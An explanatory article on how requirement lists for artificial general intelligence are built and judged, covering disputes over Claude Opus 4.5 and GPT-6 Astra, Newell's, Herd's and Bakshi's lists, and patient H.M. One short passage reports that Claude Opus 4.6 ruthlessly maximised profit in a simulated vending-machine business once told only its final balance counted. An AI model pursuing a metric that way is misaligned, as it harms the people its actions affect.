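# Requirement lists for artificial general intelligence: tiers, hardness, and what needs a new architecture

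## What a requirement list is and what it is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam. No test for it is generally accepted. A requirement list is an attempt to supply one. Its author writes down the conditions that any generally intelligent system would have to meet, and anyone can then check a real system against them. Existing lists differ widely. Hendrycks and co-authors define AGI by ten cognitive abilities, Šprogar sets twelve requirements, and Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, names twenty-three constraints.

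### The argument over Claude Opus 4.5

A dispute at the end of 2025 shows why people want such lists. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a large language model, on 24 November. A few weeks later Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, posted that Opus 4.5 running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was "basically AGI". He also thought it met the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI 147 flash forward*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, reprinted the exchange that followed.

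Ball based his case on what he could now get done. He wrote that anyone could have software made to order with fairly high reliability. *Among the Agents*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists a month of such work: automated invoices, a model that predicts US corn yields, and replications of three machine-learning papers. There he makes the milder claim that coding agents "meet some definitions" of AGI, and he calls them "infant AGI".

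Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people still earned most wages, that labour productivity had not risen by half, and that wider use of the model would not raise it that much. Ball objected that this makes mass displacement of human workers part of what the term means. He said the model already had the raw capability, but the economy had not had time to absorb it. Greenblatt answered that he treated wages as evidence of whether a system met the definition, not as part of the definition, because somebody would notice if a system outperformed people at most paid work.

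On 5 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and studies the risk of an AI takeover, argued in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) that Opus 4.5 did not meet OpenAI's definition. People do useful cognitive things that it could not yet do, she wrote, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She did not think better software around the model would close the gap, because AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

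All three were interpreting the same sentence from OpenAI. Ball judged the model by what a willing user could do with it, Greenblatt looked for the economic effects that such a system should have, and Cotra looked for things that people can do and the model can't. More facts about Opus 4.5 would not have resolved their disagreement. Others used even looser standards. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quoted that January, held that AGI had arrived because language models, unlike earlier AI systems, are not limited to the purpose they were trained for.

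Single examples are a weak way to set a standard. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, the next Anthropic model more or less did maximise profits in a simulated vending-machine business, and did so ruthlessly, after being told that only its final bank balance would count. This may not answer Cotra, because the business was simulated. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes a real San Francisco shop under AI management that fell behind on its rent, granted staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. Unless people state in advance what the vending machine is an example of, each side can pick the case that supports its view.

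The dispute resumed in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

Cotra dropped the word and chose a clearer milestone: a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, could keep making copies of itself if every human died. She thought this was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she debated it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks it may never happen. Their disagreement is about the future, so the milestone serves its purpose. But it is a poor substitute for a requirement list because it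 depends on what people have built and deployed as well as on what the AI can do. For example, even an extremely capable system could miss the milestone because it lacked a quartz mine.

### A working definition

General intelligence here means the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. The wording follows Bakshi, who derives it from two older proposals.

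Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in 2007, defined an agent's intelligence as its performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. No procedure computes K in general, so the formula works as a definition but nobody can run it exactly as a test. François Chollet argued in 2019 that we should measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills from little experience, rather than how many skills it already has. He built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure that efficiency.

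The two ideas partly conflict, because "given enough time" allows a learner so slow that Chollet would rate it very low. The definition sets no time limit, so anyone who turns it into a list has to choose one.

OpenAI's charter definition, by contrast, covers only paid work that a system can already do. A company might in principle satisfy it by training a system on one occupation after another until it covered most of the economy, yet that system could still fail at a new occupation. Conversely, a system that could learn anything, but at ten times the cost of a human trainee, would meet the working definition and might displace hardly anyone. The charter definition's advantage is that employers and statisticians can check it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, regard it as one of several redefinitions that weakened the term AGI,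 which originally meant flexible competence in novel situations.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value. For some years a good deal of money depended on what counted as AGI, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a clause that AGI's arrival would trigger. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the trigger, and that Brockman now describes AGI as more of a spiritual concept.

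### Definitions, benchmarks and forecasts

A requirement list turns a definition of "generally intelligent" into properties an engineer can look for in a particular machine. Each entry needs an argument connecting it to the definition. Bakshi makes this connection explicit by keeping a constraint on his list only if a system without the property would fall short of the working definition in some non-trivial class of domains. If the definition changes, the list should change too. For example, learning a new trade from a few weeks' experience is plainly relevant to Bakshi's definition but only indirectly relevant to OpenAI's.

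A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can provide evidence on one or more entries in a requirement list, but people can doubt the benchmark and still keep those entries. A forecast is a claim about when something will happen.

People often confuse requirement lists with forecasts. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* bases its forecast partly on leading models' poor results on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of Chollet's puzzles. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor in which the player has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. This result weakens the evidence for the forecast, though the forecast may still come true. No score can determine whether coping with unfamiliar problems belongs on a requirement list.

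Forecasts are also less useful when nobody states the standard for AGI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalls a panel where others expected AGI within five years, by the moderator's very demanding definition. Eight of the ten panellists then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they asked what AGI really meant and said that we kind of had it already.

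### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A petrol car can't run without fuel, so fuel is a *necessary* condition for running. It is not a *sufficient* condition, meaning one that guarantees the result, because a car with a full tank and a flat battery won't start. Fuel, a charged battery, a sound engine and everything else on a complete checklist would together be sufficient, but the mechanic has to be sure that nothing is missing from the checklist.

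Most entries on requirement lists are meant as necessary conditions, so clearly failing one is enough to rule a system out. Passing every entry proves general intelligence only if the list is complete, which is much harder to argue for than any single entry. Cotra's reply to Ball makes the easier kind of argument, by pointing to something people can do and the model can't.

The February 2026 post *AGI is here* lists what its author would have required of AGI in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and the pursuit of goals. It concludes that the newest models meet these requirements and that AGI has therefore arrived, at least in a "minimum viable" form. That conclusion follows only if meeting this short list is sufficient for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the parallel inference from benchmarks, arguing that even impressive success on particular tasks does not establish general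 competence.

A list of necessary conditions can also err by including human habits that an intelligent system doesn't need. Failing to meet such a condition doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

### What a system does and how it works inside

Some requirements are behavioural, meaning they concern only what a system does. One example is "learns the rules of an unfamiliar game and still plays it well a month later". It makes no difference whether the player uses neurons, a neural network or a card index. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, takes this approach to general intelligence as a whole, looking at "what it does, not what it 'is'".

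Structural requirements concern how the system works inside, such as a requirement that its internal connections change while it is in use. Bakshi's constraints are structural, since he looks for the properties a general intelligence would need to do what it does.

Behavioural requirements are easier to test, because an examiner needs only the system and some tasks. But the examiner can try only a finite number of tasks and wants a verdict about an unlimited number. Structural requirements could in principle help by explaining *why* good performance should carry over to new cases, but they need a much stronger argument, that no differently built system could produce the same behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint that people mistake statistical approximation for intelligence itself can be read as either kind of requirement. It is testable if it predicts that the models will fail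 in new situations, but not if it means that approximation wouldn't count as intelligence even if it never failed.

### How a large language model works

Most structural claims about today's systems are about one design, the *transformer*, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. The network passes these rows through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's row takes in information from the tokens before it, in proportions that the network computes anew for each text. The network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the system writes its answer one token at a time.

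The *weights* are the numbers that determine what happens in each layer. GPT-3, a 2020 model, had 175 billion of them. They start out random. During training, the network predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on practice tasks with checkable results. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations don't update the knowledge stored in them. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reports that Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with reliable knowledge only up to March of that year.

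During use, the model can take in only the text in its *context window*. For Opus 4.5 that was 200,000 tokens. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 5 had a window of a million, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. A model can learn a good deal from this text, such as the conventions of a company's code or the rules of an invented game. But this learning does not change the weights, so once the text is gone, the next conversation starts from the same network as the last one.

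*Scaffolding* is the software around the model. In Claude Code, the model runs on remote servers, but the scaffolding lets it read and change files on the user's computer, run commands and see the results. The model can also write notes to a file and read them another day, which makes up for some of what its weights do not retain. Scaffolding used to run a test is usually called a harness, and it can greatly affect the score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness. AGI Society notes that the same model reached 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who checks "a system" against a list therefore has to say whether the system includes the scaffolding. Ball's claim was about Opus 4.5 *in Claude Code*, and the model alone would have been a much worse candidate.

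### Why it matters whether a gap needs a new architecture

If a system fails a requirement such as learning on the job, better scaffolding might fix the problem within months. More training of the present kind might also fix it, at a price that companies can roughly estimate. Or the fix may need an architecture that nobody has designed yet, in which case nobody can say much about when it will arrive.

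That is why people who agree on the gaps can make forecasts that are decades apart. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including continual learning and data efficiency, that it says scaling will not solve. On that view, AGI has to wait for the solutions, and basic science has no set timetable. Brockman, by contrast, put himself at "70 to 80% there" in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, from before Astra's release, and expected AGI with uneven abilities within a couple of years.

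Budgets depend on the same question. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described the supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, he argued, rehearsing all these skills in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. This dilemma is slightly too simple, because a laboratory might rationally buy the Excel skills for the revenue they bring in the meantime, or hope that a model with enough rehearsed skills will help invent one that learns better. But Patel is right that the spending fits oddly with a belief that human-like learning is close. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom R&D World also quotes, calls the money staked on AGI being close "literally a trillion dollar bet".

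## Choosing what goes on the list

Requirement lists draw mainly on four sources: psychological research on human abilities, neuroscience research on the brain, the failures of current AI systems, and the demands that employers, courts and markets make on anyone who deals with them. Each source has a bias. Psychology and neuroscience supply human traits, whether or not a machine would need them. Authors who start from the failures of current models tend to list what the models lack and forget what they already have. Employers and courts want someone they can hold to account, so their demands may exclude a capable system because it can't be sued.

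### Newell's criteria

The early model for these lists comes from psychology. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained that his colleagues had become absorbed in narrow issues and lost sight of how a person functions at all. He published thirteen criteria for a theory of the human mind in 1980 and revised them slightly in 1990. In 2003, John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University reduced the list to twelve, named it the Newell Test, and used it to grade two theories.

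One was classical connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. It is an ancestor of today's neural networks. The other was ACT-R, Anderson's own theory, in which the mind works with stored facts and if-then rules, and past use largely determines which fact or rule comes up next. A course handout, University at Buffalo's *Anderson & Lebiere (2003) quotes* (2009), reproduces the grades:

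| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Behave as an almost arbitrary function of the environment | Mixed | Better |
| Operate in real time | Worse | Best |
| Show effective adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Use vast amounts of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Cope with error, the unexpected and the unknown | Mixed | Better |
| Integrate diverse knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Use natural language | Better | Worse |
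| Exhibit self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
| Learn from the environment | Better | Better |
| Acquire abilities through development | Better | Worse |
| Arise through evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Be realisable within the brain | Best | Worse |

The grades are easy to misread because they rank each theory's results only against its own other results. Every theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", however good or bad it is overall. Anderson and Lebiere had first planned to give ACT-R ordinary letter grades. During peer review they agreed to grade a second theory too, then decided it made no sense to mark their own theory in competition with somebody else's. A theory's supporters can use the grades to see where to work next, but the grades can't show that it meets any of the criteria.

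*Poppering the Newell test* (2003), a published reply, criticises the Newell test for stressing the areas a theory should cover instead of trying to exclude false predictions. The same criticism applies to a requirement list if nobody has said what would count against an entry.

Anderson and Lebiere also had to revise some of the entries. Newell's sixth criterion was originally that the mind uses symbols and abstractions. They thought he had confused a mechanism with its function, and replaced the criterion with the ability to combine knowledge, as people do in inference and analogy. The change was fair because connectionists deny that the mind fundamentally works with symbols, so their models would have failed the original criterion automatically. A network could pass the new one by drawing the right inferences.

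They had more trouble with self-awareness. Newell admitted that he could not see what function it served. In 2003 ACT-R got a "worse" on it because it had no account of things like subliminal perception. But in 2007, according to the later quotations in the University at Buffalo handout, Anderson said he was willing to call ACT-R conscious, because he took consciousness to be just the ability to access and reflect on what the system currently holds in its short-term stores. The 2003 paper had already described those stores in much the same way, so the change seems to have been mostly in what he was prepared to call consciousness. If an entry on an AGI list is defined this loosely, a system could go from failing to passing without being changed.

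Newell wanted a theory of the human mind, so not everything on his list applies to machines. An AGI list can omit the last three criteria, because a machine that could acquire any skill would not need a childhood, ancestors or neurons. "Real time" meant human time, so it belongs on an AGI list only if the definition sets a speed. Newell used the first criterion to mean the flexibility that lets people learn air-traffic control or programming, which nothing in their evolutionary history prepared them for. That is nearly the working definition of general intelligence, so it is of little use as one entry among twelve. The strongest candidates are in the middle of the list, such as learning and coping with the unexpected.

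### Herd's five

Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades, proposed a much shorter list in *Real AGI*, a 2024 forum post. "Real" stands for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". Herd defines reasoning as deliberate thought that trades time for accuracy, and reflection as thinking about one's own thinking. Autonomy means acting without close direction, and learning has to continue during use. He uses "entity" to suggest a whole mind rather than a tool.

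Herd tries to derive all five from full generality, the human ability to think about anything with some success. That includes thinking about one's own thinking, so a fully general system has to be reflective, and reflection lets it organise its mental steps into reasoning. It also has to learn during use, or it could not think about subjects missing from its training. Full generality "almost" requires autonomy, so that the system can go and find new information. A system with all these properties is functionally coherent and pursues goals, and so is an entity.

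It is a good way to argue, but some steps are weaker than others. It isn't obvious that general intelligence requires autonomy, since an adviser could give excellent answers on any subject without ever starting anything. Herd may concede this when he writes "almost". "Entity" follows from the other four, so listing it adds nothing to check. In the discussion below the post, Herd also doubts whether reflection is worth treating as a separate ability, since it is just intelligence applied to oneself. These objections leave perhaps three entries on the list.

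Herd counts four kinds of continuous learning in people: working memory, the gradual build-up of facts and habits, episodic memory for particular moments, and learning from reward. He credited the language-model agents of the time with "one and a fraction" of these, the one being the context window, which he treats as their working memory. But a model can read and think about an unfamiliar subject within its context window, so his argument from the need to handle new subjects doesn't by itself show that the other three kinds are necessary. He would need a further premise, such as that some subjects are too big to take in at one sitting.

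One commenter expected combining these abilities to be harder than building the language model had been. If so, "the abilities work together in one system" may deserve its own entry, similar to Newell's sixth. Herd clearly doesn't mean five separate programs that each pass one item.

### Bakshi's admission tests

Neither Newell nor Herd gave rules for deciding what gets in. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, does. He draws his evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and also uses science fiction, though only as a source of ideas. A candidate has to pass four tests:

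1. *Necessity.* Any general intelligence must have the property. It isn't enough that people happen to have it.
2. *Independence.* The entry must not follow from another entry or be a special case of one.
3. *A distinct level of description.* The entry must operate at a level, such as computation or social norms, "not captured by any other entry".
4. *Evidential support.* At least two independent research traditions must support it.

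He illustrates the method with symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's internal symbols connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. AI researchers have discussed this problem for decades. Anthropologists have observed that people build concepts by handling the things that words refer to. A court can't use a witness whose words don't refer to the same objects and people as everyone else's, and markets fail when prices stop tracking real supply and demand.

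The test for a distinct level can't be right if taken literally, because Bakshi's own map has twenty-three entries on five levels, so most entries share a level. He later gives a more workable rule for revising the list, which is to merge two entries if they share a level and neither explains anything that the other misses. This rule is close to the independence test, with levels as an aid to applying it.

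Bakshi began with thirty candidates. "Idea tokenisation" and "compression" became one entry, representational granularity, because both concern how coarsely a mind should encode information. This merger seems right. One formal theory even covers both, holding that the best model of some data is the shortest program that generates it.

He also merged "attention bottleneck" with "world model construction" into "attentional resource", reasoning that both concern allocating limited resources over a representation of the world. This is harder to accept, because a system might have an accurate model of its surroundings and still waste all its effort on the wrong part of them. The appendix then narrows the merged entry to a third matter that its name does not suggest: whether a system revises the knowledge stored in its weights as new evidence arrives.

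The final list has eight clusters. Italics mark the six entries that Bakshi treats in full:

| Cluster | Entries |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Representational granularity, attentional resource, *causal reasoning*, curiosity |
| Identity and continuity | Continuity of identity, self-model, semantic stability |
| Learning and knowledge | Narrative reasoning, error correction, layered learning, *cultural transmission* |
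| Social systems | Social intelligence, structured disagreement |
| Institutional systems | *Institutional intelligence*, interpretation, systemic coherence |
| Economics and evolution | Evolutionary dynamics, *incentive compatibility* |
| Human foundations | *Embodiment*, emotion and valuation, intrinsic goal formation |
| Environment and context | *Symbol grounding*, time horizon |

Incentive compatibility is, roughly, the ability to deal with others who have private information and different aims. Cultural transmission is taking part as each generation inherits and extends what earlier ones knew. Semantic stability is keeping the meanings of words steady over time, as courts do with the words of a statute.

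Bakshi's list omits using language, which was on Newell's. Bakshi may think it fails the necessity test. He may also have omitted it because he describes each entry by a gap between current systems and something better, and current systems have no obvious gap in producing fluent language. The omission does no harm if the aim is to find what today's models lack, but it would matter if someone applied the list to a robot that could not talk.

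The list shrank from thirty candidates to twenty-three. Five mergers removed six of them, and Bakshi dropped the seventh, multi-agent coordination, because two other entries already covered it. All seven were removed for overlap, and apparently none for failing the necessity test, which is supposed to separate real requirements from human peculiarities.

Bakshi's list is best read as a well-organised set of candidates, because a test of necessity could have removed several entries. He calls the seventeen entries without full treatment "candidate constraints", and in the appendix he leaves open whether curiosity, continuity of identity, layered learning and internally generated goals are necessary, so those four can't have passed such a test. He concedes that he has defended necessity better for symbol grounding and causal reasoning than for embodiment and social intelligence. Even among the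 six entries he treats fully, he says it is hard to establish that a general intelligence must take part in cultural transmission rather than just have access to its products.

### A sample of one

Requirements are hard to choose because humans are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study. Bakshi acknowledges this and relies on the necessity test to deal with it. But any trait that all people share will look necessary if people are the only examples. All people sleep, for instance, yet nobody puts sleep on a requirement list, because it is easy to imagine something that learns whatever it likes and never sleeps. Imagination is weak evidence, though. Some people find it equally easy to imagine a general intelligence without a body, and others think those people are fooling themselves.

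For a few entries, a thought experiment is enough to decide whether they belong on the list. The entry "Evolutionary dynamics" refers to the robustness that natural selection gave human intelligence. If somebody assembled an exact physical copy of a living person in a laboratory, the copy would be able to learn everything the original could, despite having no evolutionary history of its own. Evolution may be a good way to produce general intelligence, but a system can have it without having evolved.

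Another problem is where to set the threshold. A person with no sense of smell can't blend perfume, judge wine properly or notice a gas leak. Those are arguably a non-trivial class of domains, which is all Bakshi's necessity test requires, yet people who lose their sense of smell are still generally intelligent. Hardly any individual could become competent in every domain, so the definition must either allow some gaps and specify how many, or exclude nearly everyone.

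People differ from one another, which makes the sample more useful than "one" suggests. If someone lacks a trait and is still generally intelligent, the trait isn't necessary. But if someone who lacks a trait is impaired, that doesn't show the trait is necessary for every intelligent system. Bakshi cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but had lost the bodily signals that normally guide choices, and who made systematically bad decisions. This is good evidence that *human* decision-making depends on such signals, but it doesn't show that every possible decision-maker needs them, just as a petrol car's need for a fuel pump doesn't show that an electric car needs one.

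### The patient who could not form new memories

Lasting memory looks like one of the safest entries on any list, and the famous case of H.M., a man in his twenties with disabling epilepsy, is a way to test it. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the result. When Brenda Milner examined H.M. in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had just been talking to another doctor. Ten months after his family moved house, he still hadn't learned the new address. He could remember a three-figure number for several minutes, but only while nothing distracted him.

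The operation did not reduce his intelligence. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before, and a long series of tests showed no deficit in his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, but his memory quotient was only 67. Scoville and Milner wrote that a casual observer would take him for a relatively normal person. They found the same pattern in D.C., a doctor with an IQ of 122, who had been in a hospital for six weeks but believed he had arrived the night before.

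H.M. took part in research for five decades, until his death in 2008 (Squire, 2009, *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*). The main finding held up, and Squire and Wixted (2011) still describe profound forgetfulness without any general intellectual loss. According to *The Nature of Amnesia*, he kept learning motor and perceptual skills normally but did not retain new facts and events.

Whether H.M. was a general intelligence depends on the definition. If general intelligence means reasoning well about whatever is in front of you, he was, and lasting memory comes off the list. If it means being able to acquire skills in any domain, as in the working definition, he wasn't, because a man who can't learn his own address in ten months can't learn contract law, however long he has. Lasting memory then stays on the list, but the entry should specify memory for facts and events, since a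 system could retain new motor skills and still have H.M.'s problem. On OpenAI's definition, the answer depends on how many jobs a person can do without lasting memory.

The verdict under the working definition may seem harsh, and some readers will want to change the definition because of it. That's legitimate, as long as they also apply the new definition to machines.

H.M. could form new memories of facts and events until he was an adult, so his case shows that someone can go on reasoning after losing that ability, but not that anyone could have learned to reason without it. A language model with fixed weights is in a partly similar position. An author therefore has to say whether an entry concerns how a system became intelligent or what it can do from now on. The working definition concerns the latter.

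### A procedure

These cases suggest a way to vet a proposed entry. Curiosity, which is on Bakshi's list, makes a convenient trial.

1. **State the entry as something a system does or fails to do.** For curiosity, this might be "explores an unfamiliar subject when nobody has offered a reward for it". If the entry has to name a mechanism, as Newell's symbols did, it is a structural requirement and needs the stronger argument that goes with one.
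2. **Look for a general intelligence that lacks it.** Imagine a clerk who can learn whatever her work requires and has no interest in anything else. The working definition grants her enough information, so she still qualifies and curiosity comes off the list. Someone might object that she must have been curious as a child, which is the problem with H.M. again. Someone else might change the definition so that the learner has to find the information herself, and then curiosity has a better claim.
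3. **Check whether another entry implies it.** Bakshi lists intrinsic goal formation separately, and cites the same 1960 book on curiosity in support of both. A system that sets its own goals could set itself the goal of finding something out. An author who wants to keep curiosity probably needs to explain what it adds.
4. **Say what observation would remove it.** Researchers could build two versions of a learning system, one with a built-in drive to explore and one without, and give both the same material in a range of unfamiliar subjects. If the version without the drive learned just as well, that would be a strong reason to treat curiosity as one way of collecting information and to drop it as a requirement.

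## What makes a requirement hard

Calling a requirement "hard" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The requirement may be mandatory, so that failing it disqualifies a system whatever else the system does well. It may be difficult, in that nobody yet knows how to build something that meets it. Or it may be out of reach for a particular design, because there is an argument that systems of that kind can't meet it.

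Bakshi's list shows how easily the claims can be confused. His necessity test is meant to ensure that every entry is required, but his summary table describes each one by a "core gap" in current systems, such as having only the goals that people assign. He then concludes that scaling (larger models with more data and computing power) can't produce AGI by itself, which is a claim about reach. He argues that the entries are distinct, so progress on one doesn't amount to progress on the others. But distinct abilities can still improve together. A longer school year may improve both reading and arithmetic, even though reading doesn't follow from arithmetic, and more training might likewise help with several entries at once. To rule that out, he needs an argument about each entry.

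### Must and should

Engineers use specific words to show whether a requirement is mandatory. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines such words for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks an item that implementers may have good reason to ignore in particular circumstances, once they have weighed the consequences. MAY marks an optional item, which each vendor can include or leave out. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals. The course slides in LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2026) also use "shall" but forbid "must", so the choice between those two words is a convention.

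The British driving test works the same way. According to the government's guide, *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but fails for a single serious or dangerous fault, however well they drive otherwise.

The example of the clerk without curiosity tested whether an entry is mandatory. If a system could fail the entry, excel at everything else and still meet the definition of general intelligence, the entry is a "should". NASA's checklist includes a similar question about the worst that could happen if the requirement were missing.

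*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) is unusually explicit about what is mandatory. It defines levels of architectural completeness and holds that a system below Level 5 is not even a candidate for true intelligence, but it leaves open whether Level 5 is sufficient. It also reports that systems meeting more of its conditions can do less. It concludes that the field has been measuring the wrong thing, but another explanation is that the conditions aren't necessary.

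Authors also disagree about whether a given requirement is a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY. Bakshi counts embodiment as a constraint on any general intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 framework in which Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite. That makes these abilities a MAY, or at most a SHOULD.

Bradner warns authors to use MUST sparingly, and not to impose a particular method when systems could work together without it. This is another reason to be suspicious of entries on an AGI list that make a particular structure mandatory.

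### What may stand in for a missing ability

A system that fails a mandatory requirement can't make up for it with strength elsewhere. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) lists ten abilities and averages a system's scores on them. Only 100% counts as AGI, so every ability is mandatory for reaching it. Below 100%, a strong ability can offset a weak one in the average.

Tools are less straightforward. The British *Driving eyesight rules* require a learner to read a number plate from 20 metres. Learners may wear glasses, which go wherever the driver goes and leave the driver to do the seeing, but they can't have a friend read the plate for them. A file of notes that an AI system writes and consults by itself is like the glasses, provided the system can have it in every task the definition covers, while a file that a developer has filled with advice about the particular task is more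 like the friend.

A human helper has general intelligence, so they might supply the ability being tested. But banning all help would be unfair, because people often ask their colleagues questions. A reasonable rule is to allow the system the same help a person would get in the same test. For example, if a new employee may ask a supervisor five questions a day, the system may also ask five.

### Evidence of difficulty

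A requirement is hard if nobody can name a method that will probably work. *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty* (Mankins, 1998), a NASA white paper, proposes a five-level scale based on the chance that a normal research effort will succeed. At Level I the chance is about 99%. An example is an engine with twice the thrust of an existing one that burns the same propellant. At Level IV the chance is about 50%, and engineers need to pursue several approaches at once. An example is an air-breathing engine that can fire hundreds of times, when the existing engines are expendable rockets. At Level V the chance is 10 to 20%, because the project depends on a fundamental breakthrough in physics, chemistry or a similar field.

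The percentages are guesses, but giving one requires thinking about the starting point and how much effort is normal. Bakshi lists core gaps without specifying either. Authors who call an entry difficult usually rely on years without progress, the lack of a known method, or expert opinion. The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge is a reason to be cautious about all three.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than Turing's. A program reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must identify what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a rule like "pick the nearest noun" is right only half the time. People should answer nearly all the questions correctly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*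 (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance at a competition in 2016. In 2018, systems built on BERT, an early transformer, did no better on a related set than always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on the main set reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

Eight years without much progress were therefore weak evidence about what would happen in the ninth. Such a record is stronger evidence that a problem is hard when many well-funded groups have tried different methods, because some problems stay unsolved for lack of interest. The method that worked was also close to existing ones. The successful programs were large pretrained transformers, the same broad kind of model as BERT, with further training on pronoun problems.

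The challenge seemed to some experts far beyond the technology of the time, but in 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy told one of its designers that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also predicted in 2011 that people would find clever brute-force techniques without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now agree with him that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. Several people had made this point before any program succeeded, so it isn't an objection invented after the fact. At a conference in 2012, one of them asked the challenge's designers whether success would by itself convince them that a program was intelligent. Anyone who rates an entry as difficult because systems fail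 a certain test should answer the same question about that test before a system passes it.

### AI-complete problems

AI researchers used to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving any one of them would require building a generally intelligent program. Shapiro argues this for language, vision and learning in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the late 1990s. People can put virtually all human knowledge into words, and a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand language, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. Vision needs general intelligence if "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough. The ultimate learning machine could go to school and learn everything else.

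The argument about vision depends almost entirely on the phrase "broadly enough". Telling a cat from a dog in a photograph is much easier than working out why a couple in a photograph are quarrelling. The argument about language shows that a fluent program needs extensive knowledge, but a system can have that knowledge and still be unable to acquire a new skill.

The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", which describes certain computing problems. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one of these problems would yield a fast method for all the others. Nobody has a comparable proof for vision and language, and LessWrong's *AI-complete* notes that people usually use the label "AI-complete" just to convey how difficult a problem is.

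The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gave vision and language as examples of AI-complete problems. Its 1993 entry, *AI-complete*, ends with the statement that all attempts to solve them "so far (1993)" had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. Cool Jargon of the Day's *AI-complete* has the same sentence with the year 1996, and a later *AI-complete* has it with 2003.

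The editors were right to include a year, because whether anybody knows how to do something changes over time. Millions of people now use programs to translate and hold conversations, but that doesn't prove the programs have solved "the Natural Language Problem". As Shapiro pointed out, nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, let alone whether a program does.

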